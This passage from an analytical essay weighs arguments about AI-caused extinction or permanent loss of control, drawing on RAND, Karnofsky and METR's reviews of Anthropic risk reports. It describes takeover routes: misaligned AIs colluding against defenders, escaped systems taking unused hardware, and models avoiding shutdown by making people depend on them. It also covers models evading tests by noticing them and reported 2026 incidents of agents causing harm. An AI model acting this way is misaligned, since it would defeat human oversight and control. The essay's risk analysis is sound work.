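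The study is therefore strong evidence that an AI with a few expert skills couldn't cause extinction by itself in the near future. It doesn't show that AI is incapable of causing extinction, and Vermeer doesn't claim it does. The team set out to defend the hypothesis that there is no scenario in which AI causes extinction, but couldn't rule out two routes. Vermeer writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill us all, and that someone might plausibly build a system that met all four conditions, perhaps by accident.

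It is reasonable to object that the team considered only familiar threats and that a superintelligence could invent others. This objection matters much less for premise 2, because a system limited to the level of human experts would have to rely mostly on the kinds of threat that human experts already understand.

### Losing control without dying out

An AI could also end humanity's control over its future while leaving people alive. According to a comment on *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to the RAND study, loss of control would probably come before extinction. An AI that had permanently taken power would not need to hurry, kill everyone in a single attack, or act before anyone noticed. Past genocides show that governments can destroy populations under their control without any advanced technology.

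If this is right, RAND tested the hardest version of the problem. Most of its four conditions are easier to meet for permanent rule than for extinction.

| RAND's condition for extinction | Equivalent for permanent loss of control |
|---|---|
| An objective of causing extinction | An objective for which lasting power is useful |
| Control over systems that could kill everyone | Enough control over force, or over things people depend on, to defeat resistance |
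| Persuasion, and secrecy until it is too late to respond | The same at first, but less need for secrecy once resistance is hopeless |
| The ability to survive without people | Not needed, as long as people keep working |

The first row makes the biggest difference. Very few goals require everyone to be dead, but according to the classic argument about power-seeking, power would make a great many easier to achieve. The last row removes the requirement that today's systems are furthest from meeting.

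However, the loss of control has to be permanent, which is hard to achieve. If an AI regime had a 1% chance of being overthrown each year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a century but only about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years. Human empires have ended because rulers died, successors fought or distant provinces broke away. Copies of an AI don't age, and they might avoid fighting over succession if they kept the same goals. The AI would still have to maintain its hardware, suppress every serious rebellion, and prevent people from building a rival. An AI that took over with expert-level skills might therefore need superintelligence to keep power. Its most likely route to permanent rule seems to be using its position to become much more capable.

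### Rival AIs and the balance of offence and defence

People defending against a rogue AI system would have AI systems too, and probably more of them, since companies and governments own most of the chips. An expert-level rogue system would therefore face human experts assisted by expert-level AI.

Karnofsky accepts that a balance of power is a reasonable reply to many frightening stories about new military technology, but he doesn't think it works if AI systems have goals that differ from ours and are willing to cooperate with each other against us. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans, and the defenders' own AIs would only add to the enemy's strength.

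So the disagreement is largely about whether the defenders' AI would side with them. If one developer's model is misaligned, another's may well be too, because the companies use similar methods and data. But two misaligned systems need not have the same goals, and each might achieve more of its own by reporting the other than by joining a risky plot. The agents that cooperated in July were all OpenAI's, so they provide little evidence about whether models from rival companies would cooperate. Monitoring a model with copies of itself is a weaker defense, since the copies may have the same flaws.

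The balance-of-power reply is much stronger if people direct the AI, for example when a state or a small group tries to seize power. The AI systems of other states would then have no reason to side with the attackers.

Even loyal AI doesn't guarantee a successful defence, because attacking may be easier than defending. Suppose a rogue system controls 1% of the world's AI capacity, and everyone else uses 5% of theirs for security. The defenders then have about five times as much capacity as the attacker. They win if stopping an attack takes three times as much effort as launching it, but if it takes ten times as much, they lose unless they at least double the share they use for security. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for any of the four capabilities.

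The balance between attack and defence also differs from field to field. In computer security, defenders can examine their own software before attackers see it, and a repaired flaw stays repaired on every machine that installs the update. This may favour defenders in the long term, but many organisations install updates late or never, so attackers have an advantage right after a new class of flaw becomes easy to find.

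Biology gives less reason for optimism, because a virus spreads by itself, whereas vaccines need testing, factories and people willing to take them. Defenders can still use protective equipment and outbreak monitoring, which need no new science and work against many pathogens. In persuasion, the balance between attack and defense is close to unknown, since an AI assistant might either warn its user about manipulative messages or produce them.

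An attacker needs only one field in which offence beats defence, provided that success in that field is enough to overpower humanity. RAND's findings are evidence that it often isn't. After a successful cyberattack or a terrible pandemic, the attacker would still face billions of people with reason to fight back.

### Institutions and physical limits

Turning skill into power usually takes organisations and time. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace at which AI transforms society will be limited more by human and organisational change than by progress in AI capabilities. They consider advanced AI a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they reject the view, which they attribute to many AI company leaders and some of the industry's strongest critics, that superintelligence would remove every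 obstacle.

They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They predicted that major economic and social effects would take decades and that control would stay mainly with people and organisations. They also expected more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

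Slow adoption would be a serious problem for Karnofsky's main scenario. He expects companies to use enormous numbers of AI systems throughout the economy because it is profitable, and perhaps to let them operate robots and weapons. With slower adoption, AI systems would have less access to what they need for a takeover, and people would have longer to notice problems.

But some of these obstacles affect only those who follow the rules. A company can't sell a drug without clinical trials, while someone who wants to do harm can ignore regulators. Professional norms, contracts and public opinion slow honest users of AI far more than they would slow a system that was stealing computing power. Physical limits apply to everyone, since experiments take time and factories need electricity and raw materials. The institutional argument is therefore better evidence that AI's benefits will arrive slowly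 than that its dangers will, except where the danger depends on people handing over control.

Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately restrict human-level AI to a small share of the available computers. He borrows an image from Carl Shulman, of "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Any system that escaped would find a great deal of unused hardware and few competitors for it. Slow adoption would make the world less dependent on AI but make it easier for a single escaped system to expand. This seems right, though an AI that suddenly acquired large amounts of hardware would be easier to notice if few others were doing so.

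Kapoor and colleagues think existing institutions need serious reform, and that resilience, society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, is the most neglected defence. Resilience could matter a lot because damage can compound before a government responds. If the damage from an attack doubles every ten days, a government that takes 60 days to respond effectively lets it grow 64-fold, while one that takes 30 days lets it grow eightfold. A faster response helps in the same way whether the threat comes from an AI, a person or a natural virus.

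### Whether warning signs would prompt a response

There would probably be warning signs before a takeover attempt, and people could respond by tightening security or halting development. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people who resent their government mostly avoid doomed attacks on it until they see a chance to act together. AI systems with harmful goals would likewise have reason to behave well and become more useful, and a few isolated incidents would not persuade the world to stop using AI.

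The incidents of summer 2026 partly tested this, and they changed how companies work. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks and extended its monitoring, and Anthropic described a month of changes to its practices. Anthropic attributed its incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Anthropic had not always put it that way. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. One is that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked this back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled this better. Both explanations contained some truth. Warning signs are difficult to interpret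 because real incidents usually have several causes, and the least alarming one is often the easiest to fix and to believe.

Calvin also complained that Anthropic's current safety policy no longer included a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop development if the company couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly decisions the company had made for safety, such as delaying Mythos and strictly filtering biology requests. But ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) pointed out that the pace of development did not fall while Amodei was calling for a slowdown.

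A more serious incident might get a stronger response, especially if it killed people. But the systems that caused the 2026 incidents were careless and did little to hide what they were doing. A patient and deceptive system would not give such warnings, so the next serious problem may be harder to notice.

### Whether people could still shut it down

Every AI system runs on physical machines, which people can turn off. Karnofsky grants that this would make a takeover harder, since most of the copies would be in a few large data centres. He thinks the AIs would therefore need their own property, safe from shutdown, and that they might get it with help from human allies or by deceiving the companies that ran them. He adds that a fairly small space could house a huge population of AIs.

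That last claim is doubtful with current hardware. His 317 million copies need about 3.2 × 10²² operations per second. Current AI chips running at full speed do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second for each kilowatt they draw, so the copies would need at least 32 gigawatts, about as much as 30 large nuclear reactors produce. If the chips ran at 20% of full speed, the copies would need up to five times as much. Nobody could hide such a large power draw. A site that drew one megawatt could run at most about 10,000 copies.

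An AI population could therefore be very large or well hidden, but not both. Better chips and software would relax this limit. If they became 100 times as efficient, 317 million copies would fit into one large data centre. For now, Karnofsky's argument is much stronger for AI systems that people run willingly, believing the systems work for them, than for a secret population.

Existing evidence suggests that people could currently shut down a rogue AI system, since the rogue deployments that METR's *Frontier Risk Report* considered plausible would not have survived a determined effort to remove them. In later years the obstacle may be more economic than technical. If hospitals, banks and power grids came to rely on a model, switching it off would do serious harm, and the people in charge would hesitate unless they were sure that something was wrong. An AI could therefore avoid shutdown by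 making people unwilling to risk it, even if they were still able to do it.

### Why METR judged the risk to be low

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic give some idea of how much protection existing defences provide. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models at the time posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. It supports this with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that is already known or appears only in some situations.

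In October METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had been shown to work. They did not think Anthropic's report came close to ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

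The review has limits of its own. METR describes it as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts, though METR says that Anthropic made no redactions and that the conclusions stayed the same.

The reason a model is judged to be low-risk matters as much as the judgment itself, as a rough calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable enough, is misaligned, and gets past the safeguards. If the probabilities are 1%, 10% and 50%, the overall risk is 0.05%. If the next model has an 80% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 4%. Limited capability was the main reason the risk was low in the first case, and it is the one protection that every AI company is trying to remove.

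Anthropic's argument would then depend on its claims about misalignment and safeguards, and the company is cautious about them. It says that catastrophic harm from hidden and pervasive misalignment is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It also says that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, and that models might notice more often than the company believes that they are being tested. If that happened, tests of both capability and alignment could be falsely reassuring.

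Anthropic's own risk ratings have risen, as we would expect. In its summer 2025 pilot report, the company called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). By August 2026, its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings had gone from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The same commentary notes that Anthropic had disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the coverage of the classifiers meant to block dangerous requests about chemistry and biology. These classifiers are a poor reason to reject premise 5 if they can be missing for most of a year without anyone realising.

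A more capable system has yet to seriously test the defences, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that they are strong. None of this shows that they would fail against such a system. METR's verdict applied to the models Anthropic had in July 2026, and the company had released a stronger one by November.
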